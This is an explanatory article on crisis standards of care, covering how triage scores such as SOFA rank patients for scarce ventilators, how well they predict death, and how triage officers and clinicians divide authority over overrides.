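# Override authority in algorithmic triage during crisis standards of care

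## Crisis standards of care, triage scores, hospital alerts and overrides

Crisis standards of care are formally declared rules for treating patients when resources are too scarce to give everyone the usual care. The Institute of Medicine (2009), a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, defined them as a substantial change in health-care operations and in the level of care hospitals can deliver, made necessary by a pandemic, earthquake or similar disaster. A hospital that runs out of ventilators or intensive-care beds may then turn to a triage protocol, the written procedure that determines who receives a score, how patients rank, who decides and how disputes are resolved. Most protocols rank patients by a triage score, a number or category that staff compute from each patient's condition. Someone must also have the authority to follow the ranking or to override it,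 which means deciding to depart from it.

Clinicians also override software in ordinary hospital work. Many hospitals run programs that scan patients' records and issue an alert when someone may have, or may soon develop, a dangerous condition. Clinicians close many of these alerts without following the recommendation. In both crisis and ordinary care, people must decide when to defer to a computed result, although hospitals give triage scores and alerts very different force.

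### From conventional to crisis care

The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009), the source of the definition above, describes a continuum of three levels of care: conventional, contingency and crisis. In conventional care, a hospital works with the rooms, staff and supplies it uses every day, even if a large accident has put them all in use. In contingency care, it departs from daily practice but still provides care that is functionally equivalent to the usual kind. In crisis care, it can no longer meet its usual standards and gives the best care that the circumstances allow. The level depends on the hospital as well as the disaster, so one event may leave a major trauma center in conventional care and push a small rural hospital into crisis care.

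The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care Implementation Guidance Scenarios* (2009) describes an invented influenza pandemic. As cases rise, hospitals shift to contingency care by cutting back elective surgery, moving some intensive-care patients to step-down units and putting ward patients in recovery areas. The governor declares a public health emergency, which loosens licensing and staffing rules. When state officials estimate that ventilators could run out at any time, the governor issues an executive order recognizing a crisis standard of care and protecting health workers who follow the plans in good faith. The state publishes guidance on ventilator triage, hospitals exhaust their remaining capacity, and triage teams start work. After seven weeks the pandemic eases and care returns to normal.

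Choosing between patients is supposed to come late in this progression. The *Template* for hospital planners from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service on emergency preparedness, lists the steps that should generally come first. Staff start by conserving the scarce treatment, for example by raising the threshold for putting someone on a ventilator. They then substitute (pumping air by hand with a bag for a while), adapt (trying to take patients off the machine earlier) and re-use parts after sterilizing them. Reallocation, which means withdrawing a resource from one patient to give it to another, is the last strategy on the list. The Institute of Medicine similarly wanted hospitals to establish, before any formal triage, that they had used all their spare capacity and asked health officials for supplies, and that transferring patients or importing equipment was impossible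 or would come too late.

The boundary between contingency and crisis was hard to identify in practice. The National Academy of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a review of the pandemic experience, points out that diagrams usually show it as a sharp vertical line. A missing ventilator puts a hospital in crisis at once, but dialysis and staffing can be stretched gradually, and clinicians could not easily tell when the added risk to patients had become significant.

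### Who declares a crisis

Under the 2009 definition, the state government declares crisis standards of care. A hospital that has exhausted its alternatives requests the declaration through the local public health authorities. The declaration activates legal powers and protections, so a doctor who withholds a ventilator under an official plan is better protected legally than one who does so alone.

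During COVID-19 most states did not follow this route. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022) found that nine state governments and one Texas county had declared crisis standards. In 11 other states, hospitals or a hospital association made a declaration without the state, and it is unclear what they gained beyond public awareness. In a further 15 states, crisis care apparently took place with no official declaration and no specific state action to support it. Conditions often shifted back and forth between contingency and crisis, which made it difficult to choose when to declare, and the report also cites anecdotal evidence of political pressure. A protocol that takes effect only on a declaration may therefore never take effect, even during a crisis.

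### The 2009 report and the state plans

American planning for such shortages began some years before the Institute of Medicine took it up. In 2004, two federal agencies convened a panel on care in mass-casualty events. An official recalls in the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2010), a summary of workshops held around the country, that hospital leaders at first refused to attend because their risk managers would not let them. Concern about avian influenza led New York to publish an early draft plan, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (2007).

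Then the H1N1 influenza pandemic arrived in 2009, and the federal health department asked the Institute of Medicine for guidance on a tight schedule. The committee held one four-day meeting and delivered its report in September. It argued that adopting crisis standards is "a forced choice" once resources run out, since a hospital that carries on as usual is likely to see more deaths and injuries. It did not write the standards itself. It recommended that each state do so, and that every state's protocol contain the same five elements:

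- a strong ethical grounding
- continuing engagement with the community and with health-care providers
- assurances about legal authority
- clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility
- clinical procedures based on evidence

The Institute of Medicine hoped that common elements would produce consistent rules across state borders. Many states wrote plans in response, but the results were uneven. *Crisis standards of care implementation at the state level* (Margus, Sarin and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the 50 states and found that 19 had official guidance, 17 were developing it and 14 had no publicly acknowledged effort. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, another review of state documents, found that only five plans, one of them a draft, were comprehensive by the 2009 elements. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues,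 2020) found ventilator allocation guidance in only 26 states, and that guidance varied widely.

States wrote and revised more plans during the pandemic. In *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023) searched 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico) and identified 44 plans. Only 32 were still public, had the state's endorsement and gave step-by-step instructions for choosing between patients. Others offered ethical principles and left the procedure to hospitals. In August 2026, the National Academies (2026) published a rapid expert consultation on how the crisis standards of care framework had worked during the pandemic and other recent emergencies, where it had gaps and how to strengthen future versions.

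### Ventilators, first allocation and reallocation

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient with respiratory failure, who cannot breathe well enough to get sufficient oxygen into the blood. *Ventilator/Ventilator Support*, a patient guide from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, compares the machine to a bellows. Air reaches the patient through a mask or, in more serious cases, a breathing tube. A patient with severe respiratory failure may die quickly without a ventilator. One machine ordinarily serves one patient, often for days, so a hospital cannot solve a shortage by giving everyone a little less, as it might with masks or some drugs.

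One academic hospital system in New York City had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anesthesia machines. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* used the system's records from spring 2020 and assumed that triage would begin once patients needed more than 250 ventilators, about 95 percent of the supply. Past that point, unless more equipment arrives or patients can move elsewhere, staff must decide who gets the next free ventilator. They may also have to decide whether a patient already on a ventilator should keep it.

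A first allocation gives an available ventilator to one of several patients who need it. Reallocation takes a ventilator away from a patient who is using it. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*, by Powell, Christ and Birkhead, describes how New York's early guidelines proposed both. The Institute of Medicine considered removal the least practiced and least well-defined form of triage, and perhaps the most ethically challenging. Both aim to give the ventilator to the patient more likely to survive, but in reallocation staff withdraw life support from an identifiable person.

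Most protocols that permit reallocation use scheduled reassessments to decide when it should happen. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published triage tools from around the world and found that 19 of the 29 built as flowcharts had staff score patients again, for example after 48 and 120 hours, to see whether they still qualified for intensive care. ASPR TRACIE advises hospitals to tell patients and families at admission that treatment is a trial and that the equipment is not theirs indefinitely. Some hospitals add a check, such as the one in AHMC Health's pandemic policy, *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021), under which a review committee examines every assessment that could lead to reallocation of a life-sustaining treatment.

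### Binding scores and advisory alerts

Under the AHMC policy, a triage officer (a clinician who applies the protocol and is not treating the patient) or a triage team assigns each candidate for intensive care an allocation score, which determines the patient's initial priority category. The score is a binding default because the category stands unless someone with authority changes it. Many protocols still leave room for judgment. Of the 20 state procedures in which Ennis and colleagues found lists of medical conditions that lower or remove a patient's priority, 16 explicitly allowed triage officers to consider unlisted conditions of similar severity.

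An alert for sepsis or deterioration is an advisory default. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and deterioration is any dangerous worsening of a patient's condition. When the software detects signs of either, it sends a message to a screen or phone, usually suggesting that a clinician examine the patient or start treatment. Normally, the patient isn't given antibiotics or moved to another bed until a clinician acts.

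A busy doctor who ignores a hospital alert has in effect rejected it, while a busy triage officer who leaves a score alone has in effect accepted it. This is one reason to be careful about applying findings from one setting to the other. Clinicians may dismiss thousands of alerts because dismissal takes one click and many alerts are false, but they would not necessarily override triage scores as often, since doing so takes a deliberate intervention and moves another patient down the list.

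Triage scores and hospital alerts also tend to use different technology. Most of the triage scores that hospitals prepared for COVID-19 were simple arithmetic rules. ASPR TRACIE found that most state plans relied in large part on SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which adds up points for dysfunction in six organ systems. Fiest and colleagues counted 52 distinct sets of triage criteria in the published literature. They classed 23 as point-based and 29 as "algorithmic", meaning that staff check a sequence of criteria one after another. Only one of the 52 came from machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rule from past cases. Many hospital alerts, by contrast, come from machine-learning models that combine many measurements. A clinician can recompute a SOFA score by hand and see which organ raised it, but may see little more than a risk estimate and a warning from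 a machine-learning model.

### Four acts called overriding

People use "override" for acts that differ in who performs them and how many patients they affect. In the simplest case, a clinician rejects a single output. For example, a nurse closes a sepsis alert because she knows the patient's heart is racing from pain after surgery. Closing an alert without taking the recommended action is a dismissal, and it doesn't change how the software works for other patients.

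One person may also overrule another. For example, an attending physician may ask for the last ventilator for her patient, and the triage officer may assign it to someone else. If the officer is following the triage score exactly, this overrules the physician without changing the computed result. Some protocols separate the two roles on purpose. Under a model hospital policy from the University of Pittsburgh (2020), treating clinicians do not make triage decisions, in order to promote objectivity, avoid conflicts of commitment and reduce moral distress.

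A hospital can suspend a tool altogether. For example, if a software update makes a deterioration alert fire for nearly every patient, managers might switch it off on all wards until the supplier repairs it. This also stops the correct warnings, and the clinicians who would have received them may have had no say in the decision.

Finally, a court or regulator can strike down a rule or force its revision. For example, a civil-rights agency might object to an age limit in a state's ventilator protocol, and hospitals across the state would then have to stop applying it. *No protocol and no liability* describes a similar case from the pandemic, a federal compliance review of Alabama's 2010 guidelines over alleged discrimination through strict age cutoffs and on the basis of intellectual disability. According to Ennis and colleagues, the federal Office for Civil Rights worked through 2020 and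 2021 to resolve complaints against the plans of at least five states, and instructed states to avoid categorical exclusions and to leave long-term survival out of triage.

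## How triage scores rank patients and how well they predict death

Overriding a triage score usually means doubting its prediction of who will survive. *Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality* (Keller and colleagues, 2022) found that 31 of the 36 US states with ventilator triage algorithms based that prediction at least partly on SOFA, and 12 of those used SOFA alone. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) points out that SOFA's designers meant it for monitoring intensive-care patients with sepsis, not for predicting who would survive a critical illness.

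### SOFA organ by organ

Each of the six organ systems scores from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), so all count equally and the total runs from 0 to 24. These are the cut-offs of the original score, which dates from 1996:

| System and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen ratio (mmHg) | 400 or more | below 400 | below 300 | below 200, with breathing support | below 100, with breathing support |
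| Clotting: platelets (thousands per microliter) | 150 or more | below 150 | below 100 | below 50 | below 20 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12.0 or more |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mmHg) or drug dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 70 or more | below 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
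| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 mL a day | 5.0 or more, or under 200 mL a day |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The drugs in the circulation row support a failing heart or raise blood pressure. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert).

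A hypothetical 58-year-old woman with severe pneumonia needs a ventilator. For now she breathes 80 percent oxygen through a pressurized mask, and the oxygen pressure in her arteries is 72 mmHg. Dividing 72 by 0.8 gives 90, which scores 4 for her lungs. Her platelet count of 90,000 scores 2, and her bilirubin of 1.5 scores 1. She receives a small dose of norepinephrine (0.05) to maintain her blood pressure, which scores 3. She is fully alert, which scores 0, and her creatinine of 1.9 scores 1. Her total score is 11.

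If the laboratory had reported a creatinine of 2.0, her kidney score would have been 2 and her total would have been 12. A repeat creatinine test on the same morning could easily differ by that much.

SOFA-2, a revision published in 2025, keeps the six systems and the 24-point maximum but changes several cut-offs and accounts for newer treatments. The protocols and accuracy studies described below use the original score, sometimes with small modifications.

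### New York's color categories

Under the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the treating physician supplies the clinical data and a triage officer or committee assigns each patient a color.

The physician first checks for conditions that cause death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as an unwitnessed cardiac arrest, or burns with a predicted survival of 10 percent or less. The list ends with a catch-all for any other equally lethal condition. It is shorter than the 2007 draft's list. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reports that the Task Force removed kidney dialysis, for example, because it does not predict death in the short term.

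SOFA then determines the color of everyone else who needs a ventilator. A patient with a score of 7 or less, or with only one failing organ, is red and has the highest priority. A score of 8 to 11 is yellow. A score above 11 is blue, the lowest category, which also holds everyone with an excluding condition. (Green is for patients who can manage without a ventilator.)

The invented patient is therefore yellow with a creatinine of 1.9 and blue with a creatinine of 2.0. Yellow patients receive ventilators only after all the red patients, and the Task Force expected none to be left for them at the peak of a pandemic. In a milder shortage, the patient would get a ventilator if yellow but not if blue.

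The Task Force cautioned against reading small differences in SOFA scores, such as 5 versus 6, as differences in the risk of death. It treated all patients in the same color category as having nearly the same chance of survival. The triage officer may not compare patients within a category and must choose between them by lottery. However, a one-point difference between 11 and 12 puts patients in different categories.

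One point can matter again after treatment begins. Suppose the patient starts on a ventilator with a score of 11 because no red patients are waiting. At the 48-hour reassessment, a score of 10 would make her red, since any decrease counts as improvement. If she still scores 11, she becomes blue and may lose the ventilator if a red patient needs it. The requirements for red are stricter at 120 hours, when she must score 7 or less and have improved further since the last assessment. If her score is that low but has fallen by fewer than 3 points in the previous 72 hours, she is yellow, and if it has not fallen, she is blue. The 120-hour chart assigns no color to a score of 8 to 11, but according to the accompanying text, a patient with that score no longer qualifies as red.

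The Task Force knew of studies from the 2009 influenza pandemic suggesting that SOFA might not adequately predict an individual's prognosis. Its clinical advisers chose to keep the score until a better tool was available, because it is easy to calculate and leaves no room for judgments about quality of life.

### The Pittsburgh points system

The University of Pittsburgh's model policy combines the severity of the acute illness with the patient's longer-term outlook. Under *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators*, which takes this approach, staff give each patient a score from 1 to 8, with lower scores meaning higher priority. Part of the score reflects the chance of surviving to leave the hospital, and the rest reflects other illnesses that limit life expectancy. Staff then sort patients into four color-coded groups. Nobody is excluded outright, and the number of ventilators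 available that day determines how many groups receive treatment.

*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that merges the university's 2020 and 2021 policies. A SOFA score below 6 adds 1 point, 6 to 8 adds 2, 9 to 11 adds 3, and anything higher adds 4. The policy adds 4 more points for a severe chronic illness, such as cirrhosis in a patient who is ineligible for a transplant or the most advanced class of heart failure in a frail patient. It subtracts 1 point for essential workers and 1 for residents of disadvantaged neighborhoods, for reasons of fairness or usefulness rather than to predict death. Age group breaks ties, and a lottery breaks any that remain.

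The Pittsburgh rules can reverse New York's order. In New York, a woman with a SOFA score of 5 and advanced heart failure is coded red and comes before a man with a SOFA score of 14 and no chronic illness, who is coded blue. Under the Pittsburgh points he comes first, because he has 4 points and she has 5 (1 for her SOFA score and 4 for her heart failure). The orders can differ because the New York Task Force counted only survival of the acute episode, while the Pittsburgh policy also gives weight to how long the patient is likely to live afterwards. The university's 2021 policy replaced both the SOFA bands and the list of illnesses with estimates of mortality, which Walsh and colleagues could not reproduce from hospital records.

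Walsh and colleagues also set out the SOFA bands of protocols from Maryland, the University of California and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. For the invented pneumonia patient, who has no chronic illness, the extra creatinine point would have these effects:

| Protocol | With a SOFA score of 11 | With a SOFA score of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Yellow (middle) | Blue (lowest) |
| Pittsburgh | 3 points | 4 points |
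| Maryland | 2 points | 3 points |
| University of California | 3 points | 3 points |
| Saskatchewan | Lower of two SOFA groups | Lower of two SOFA groups |

The same blood test lowers her priority in three places and makes no difference in the other two.

### Ontario's estimate of 12-month mortality

Ontario's planners chose not to use SOFA. *A framework for critical care triage during a major surge* (Downar, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes their approach, in which a physician estimates the probability that a patient will die within 12 months of becoming critically ill. A regional authority sets the level of triage according to the severity of the surge. At level 1, patients have priority for critical care if their estimated risk is below 80 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent at level 2 and 30 percent at level 3, which in effect limits priority to people with no underlying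 condition that raises their risk. A patient with an estimated risk of 40 percent would lose priority if the authority moved from level 2 to level 3, even if her condition had not changed.

A second physician must verify each assessment. Downar and colleagues made the ranges wide to allow for uncertainty in prognosis, so a single laboratory value is unlikely to decide a case. But nobody can recompute the estimate by simple addition, as a colleague could with SOFA. Two careful physicians might put the same patient at 45 and 55 percent, and at level 2 the outcome would depend on the framework's rule for resolving their disagreement.

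The framework leaves out measures of acute severity such as SOFA. In a supplement to their article, Downar and colleagues explain that they preferred to assess each patient individually, using published evidence or expert guidance about the patient's particular condition. They expected this to reduce bias and make access more consistent. Ontario never used the framework. Quebec and Israel adopted modified versions of an early draft but, as far as Downar and colleagues know, did not use them either.

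In January 2021, Ontario's critical-care command center nevertheless sent hospitals an Emergency Standard of Care that relied heavily on the framework, according to the Bioethics Table (2021), the advisory group that drafted the framework. Physicians entered clinical information into an accompanying online Short Term Mortality Risk Calculator and received a triage priority score.

Most of what is publicly known about the calculator comes from a critic, the AODA Alliance, a coalition of disability advocates. The Alliance learned of it from a training webinar for doctors and examined it in *A Deeply Troubling Issue of Life and Death* (2021). For some patients over 65 with a terminal illness, the calculator used the Clinical Frailty Scale, which takes into account whether a person can dress, bathe, shop or handle money without help. For cancer patients, it used a scale from fully active to completely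 disabled. The Alliance objected that both scales count disability against the patient. It also warned that a computed number could leave doctors feeling that the calculator had made the decision instead of them.

The dispute was partly about whether anyone can make such a prediction. The head of one Toronto intensive-care unit said that doctors would have to "guesstimate" what would happen a year later. Downar told the webinar audience that the method was an individual assessment, not a checklist. He agreed that predicting one person's survival is hard, but argued that published data on groups allow more confidence, at least within ranges as broad as Ontario's. His argument supports the average accuracy of the estimates, but a physician can't tell from it whether her patient is typical of the group.

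### How well SOFA predicts death

Researchers usually measure how well a score ranks patients with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every patient who died had a higher score than every patient who survived.

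In 2021 Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on the kind of patient planners had intended it for. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they studied 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed mechanical ventilation at 18 US intensive-care units, and calculated SOFA from the worst values in the 48 hours before intubation. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.59. A triage officer using SOFA to choose between a patient who would survive and one who would die would have chosen wrongly about four times in ten. Age alone predicted death better, with an AUC of 0.66.

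ContagionLive's *SOFA score insufficient for predicting COVID-19 mortality before intubation* summarizes the reasons Raschke and colleagues suggested for the poor result. All of these patients had respiratory failure, the main cause of death in COVID-19. Their scores varied less than those in earlier research, and fewer of them had the very low totals that reliably indicate survival. SOFA separates the very sick from the mildly ill better than it separates the very sick from one another, but triage during a ventilator shortage requires comparing very sick patients.

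Keller and colleagues confirmed on a larger scale that SOFA predicted short-term death poorly, using data from more than 15,000 ventilated COVID-19 patients in 86 US health systems. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* notes in a summary of their work that SOFA did worse than age.

How well SOFA predicts death seems to depend on the disease. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that age was the better predictor among patients with COVID-19, with an AUC of 0.795 against 0.679 for SOFA. Among intensive-care patients without COVID-19, SOFA was better, with 0.735 against 0.628 for age. Planners who chose SOFA before the pandemic therefore had some evidence for it, but only from patients with other illnesses. Researchers later built scores specifically for COVID-19, such as the one in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation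 (C-TIME)*, which applies when a patient needs a ventilator. Such a score can't exist at the start of a pandemic because its designers need records of patients whose outcomes are already known.

Some studies have found much higher accuracy. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 at Henry Ford Hospital, but only 111 of the 320 patients went on a ventilator, so the sample included many less severe cases. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first score had an AUC of 0.57, while the average score over the stay in intensive care had one of 0.77. Clinicians don't have that average when they decide who gets a ventilator, though it may describe the course of an illness well. The higher AUC lends some support to reassessments, since they use information from after treatment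 began.

### Broad categories and tied patients

SOFA scores hold little information about who will survive, and sorting them into a few bands discards some of it. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 critically ill adults at 22 Midwestern hospitals between 2020 and 2022. They built a sample in which 90 percent of hospital admissions were COVID-19 cases, to resemble a severe surge, and counted a separate episode each time a patient needed life support. They fitted their models on the Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on those around St. Louis. There, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's three SOFA bands had an AUC of 0.51, so the bands identified survivors hardly better than a lottery would.

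Ties were also very common. The SOFA score was 7 or less in 77 percent of the St. Louis episodes. Most of these patients would have been in New York's red category, and if there were too few ventilators for all of them, the ventilators would have been allocated by lottery. The score was above New York's cut-off of 11 in only 1.7 percent of episodes, so the cut-off would have affected few people.

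*Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* (2021), by Jezmir and colleagues, compares three triage approaches in 2,272 ventilated adults with COVID-19: SOFA scores grouped into bands, banded SOFA scores plus chronic illnesses, and the raw SOFA total. All three predicted death only modestly. Finer scoring breaks ties between patients, but it can't add much accuracy if the underlying score is only weakly related to death.

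### Errors by age and race

A score may also consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk of death for one group of patients. Researchers check for this by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths. In the St. Louis hospitals, the death rate predicted from SOFA for life-support episodes was 13 percent in patients under 40 and 14 percent in patients over 80. The actual rates were 5 percent and 31 percent. A protocol that relies on SOFA alone would therefore underestimate young patients' chances of survival and overestimate those of old patients.

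Hermsen and colleagues proposed adding age to the score:

combined score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

Each decade of age counts the same as 2.6 SOFA points. The formula gives a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 about 12 points and a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 17.5 points, so the younger patient comes first. New York's system reverses the order, placing the younger patient in the yellow category and the older one in the higher-priority red category. The combined score raised the AUC in the St. Louis group from 0.54 to 0.62, which still leaves many errors. Many states removed age from their plans after guidance from federal civil-rights officials, so its use is also a legal question.

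The same study found a smaller error by race. In the Chicago-area hospitals, SOFA predicted that 23.6 percent of episodes in Black patients would end in death, but 20.5 percent did. It underestimated deaths among white patients, predicting 22.9 percent when the observed figure was 25.9 percent. Around St. Louis, SOFA again overestimated deaths among Black patients, predicting 13.6 percent when 12.0 percent died. Adding age reduced the overestimate for Black patients in both places but did not eliminate it. Hermsen and colleagues cite 2021 studies by Miller and colleagues and by Ashana and colleagues that also found SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients.

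The kidney component is a likely cause. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and it keeps creatinine high for years. SOFA gives a long-standing high value the same points as one caused by sudden kidney failure. A Black patient may therefore enter triage with one or two points that have little to do with the present illness, and as the invented case showed, one point can change a patient's category.

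None of the 22 hospitals had run out of ventilators or activated crisis standards, so the figures show how SOFA would have misestimated risk but not how many patients would have gone without a ventilator as a result. That number also depends on the size of the shortage, the order in which patients arrive and the rules for reassessment.

### Simulating a shortage

Walsh and colleagues built a simulation that includes those factors. They used the records of 2,365 adults who went on ventilators in the same New York City hospital system that the earlier simulation of the state's guideline used. The crisis again begins when ventilator use reaches 95 percent of the pre-pandemic supply, or 71.8 percent of peak use in spring 2020. From then on, the program triages patients and assigns the available ventilators at 10 a.m. each day. At the end of each day, it removes patients who have died or come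 off the ventilator.

It compares eight strategies: a pure lottery, first come first served, the five protocols in the table above, and an improved version of New York's. At 120 hours, New York's blue category includes both a patient with a low but unchanged SOFA score and a patient with a score of 15. Under New York's rules, a lottery would decide which of them loses the ventilator first. Under the improved version, the sicker patient does.

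The program ran each strategy 10,000 times because lotteries and tie-breaks come out differently on each run. Walsh and colleagues assumed that everyone who lost or never received a ventilator would die, but they also tested versions in which 70 or 90 percent of those who had survived in reality would die. Their May 2026 paper describes only the method and leaves the results on survival, efficiency and fairness to a separate publication, so it doesn't establish which strategy would save the most lives.

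Missing test results are a practical problem for this method. When a SOFA component was missing and had no substitute, Walsh and colleagues set it to zero, as if the organ were normal. They note that this matches what happens in practice, and Hermsen and colleagues likewise expected clinicians to add up whatever values they had. At the first assessment, a missing test can make a patient look healthier and so raise her priority. At reassessment, the same gap can make her look as if she is getting worse. If nobody measures her bilirubin on the first day and it comes back as 2.5 two days later, her total rises by 2 points even if her liver has not changed. Under New York's rules, she could lose the ventilator because of this apparent decline.

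### Which errors a clinician can see

A bedside clinician can catch these errors because the evidence is in one patient's chart. She can see that nobody ordered the bilirubin test, that a creatinine result is out of date, or that a patient scores badly for consciousness because he is sedated. She may also know that the pneumonia patient's creatinine has been 1.9 for ten years. In that case, she can explain that the kidney point reflects an old condition, so the total overstates the acute illness.

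A doctor can't tell from her own patients that SOFA overestimates deaths among Black patients in general. In the Chicago-area figures, the gap was about 3 deaths per 100 episodes. Among 20 such patients, that is less than one death, too few to notice amid the normal variation in intensive care. The poor AUC is just as hard to detect from experience, since every doctor has seen patients with high scores die and patients with low scores recover. Finding these faults requires comparing many predictions with outcomes, and correcting them means changing the score for everyone.

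A doctor may well suspect that a 30-year-old with a triage score of 9 is more likely to survive than the score implies, and the data support her. But she can't confirm it from one case, and a triage officer who acted on her suspicion would violate New York's guidelines, which rule out advanced age as a triage criterion.

Actual rationing would make a score's mistakes even harder to find. Researchers could check SOFA against outcomes in New York, Chicago and St. Louis because the patients they studied had received treatment, including those with the worst scores, some of whom lived. If a hospital withheld ventilators from everyone in the lowest-priority category, nearly all of them would die, and their deaths would appear to confirm the prediction.

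## Who decides under a triage protocol and how clinicians' disagreements are settled

A doctor who thinks a triage score is wrong about her patient usually can't change the result herself. New York's guidelines give the decision to someone who never meets the patient. Some other countries left it with the treating team, while others required two or three specialists to decide together. The rule for settling disagreements affects how many patients a hospital wrongly refuses and how many it wrongly accepts.

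### One request for a ventilator in New York

This time, the invented pneumonia patient has a creatinine result that brings her SOFA score to 12. Her attending physician, who is in charge of her treatment, examines her and sends the clinical data to the triage officer. Under the guidelines of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, the officer has no direct contact with the patient and decides from those data alone. A hospital may use a triage committee instead of a single officer. Han and Koch, who worked on the guidelines, note that some hospitals may prefer a group decision but that a rural hospital may not have enough staff for a committee.

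A score of 12 puts the patient in the blue category, so the officer refuses her a ventilator. The attending physician continues to treat her with other forms of oxygen delivery, antiviral drugs and palliative care. If more ventilators arrive, the officer reviews her case again.

If she had scored 11 and been put on a spare ventilator, the officer would have decided whether she kept it at the two reassessments described earlier and every 48 hours after that. Between assessments, the officer could have taken it away only if she developed an excluding condition and an eligible patient was waiting. When a red patient needs a ventilator and none is free, the officer takes one from a blue patient, or from a yellow patient if no blue patient is on one, and chooses within the group by lot. If every patient on a ventilator is red, nobody loses one.

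The officer can therefore end a patient's life support but has little freedom to choose which patient's. The officer may not consider race, ability to pay or perceived quality of life. Being under 18 is the only personal characteristic that may count, and only to break a tie between a child and an adult whose chances are otherwise equal. The Task Force also advises officers to decide case by case and consider all relevant clinical factors. This advice is hard to reconcile with fixed cut-offs, and two officers could reasonably disagree about how much discretion it gives them.

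The guidelines are voluntary, so an officer has these powers only where a hospital adopts them. The Task Force preferred voluntary guidelines to binding regulations because nobody had tried the protocol in a real emergency, and regulations are slow to adapt to changes in clinical knowledge.

Under the policy of AHMC Health, the hospital company whose scoring rules were described earlier, the triage officer and the attending physician then decide together how to tell the family. A doctor who asked for the ventilator and didn't get it may therefore have to help explain the refusal.

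### Why New York separates treating from deciding

The Task Force separates the roles of attending physician and triage officer mainly because of the duty to care, the obligation of health workers to look after the patients in front of them. Its ethical framework also includes a duty to manage scarce resources responsibly. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it can't fully meet both duties. New York therefore makes the attending physician responsible for care and the triage officer responsible for allocating resources, so the attending physician never has to rule against her own patient.

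Consistency is another reason to have a triage officer decide. The Task Force wanted hospitals to apply the protocol in the same way to everyone, and it rejected allocation by physicians' judgment alone, partly because that approach is often subjective. When an officer decides, a patient gains no advantage from having an unusually persuasive doctor. An officer who handles every request in a hospital is also more likely than a ward doctor to know how many ventilators are free.

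The triage officer sees only the numbers, while the attending physician can tell when a point in the score reflects an old kidney condition or a sedative. The score remains unchanged unless the physician includes that explanation and the officer is allowed to act on it.

Attending physicians also have to advocate for their patients differently. The triage officer may not compare patients with one another, so arguing that one patient would benefit more than another doesn't help. The best argument is that the data are wrong or incomplete. Even that argument has limits in New York, where the Task Force recommended that challenges made before a decision takes effect address only procedural errors, such as a failure to consider all the relevant criteria.

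San Diego County gave clinicians a broader right to object. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* (Devereaux, Yang et al., 2020) describes how planners there prepared 22 hospitals for triage in three weeks. Clinicians could ask the triage team to re-evaluate a patient based on new or updated clinical information. A ten-year record of high creatinine might qualify, but the team would still need authority to disregard the point that high creatinine adds to the patient's triage score.

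Assigning triage decisions to a separate officer removes the attending physician's formal power over them, but under every protocol she keeps some indirect influence because she supplies the measurements used to score her patient. She decides when to repeat a blood test, and she must use judgment to score a sedated patient's consciousness. A doctor determined to get her patient a ventilator could resolve every doubtful measurement in the patient's favor, and a triage officer who never visits the bedside would have trouble noticing.

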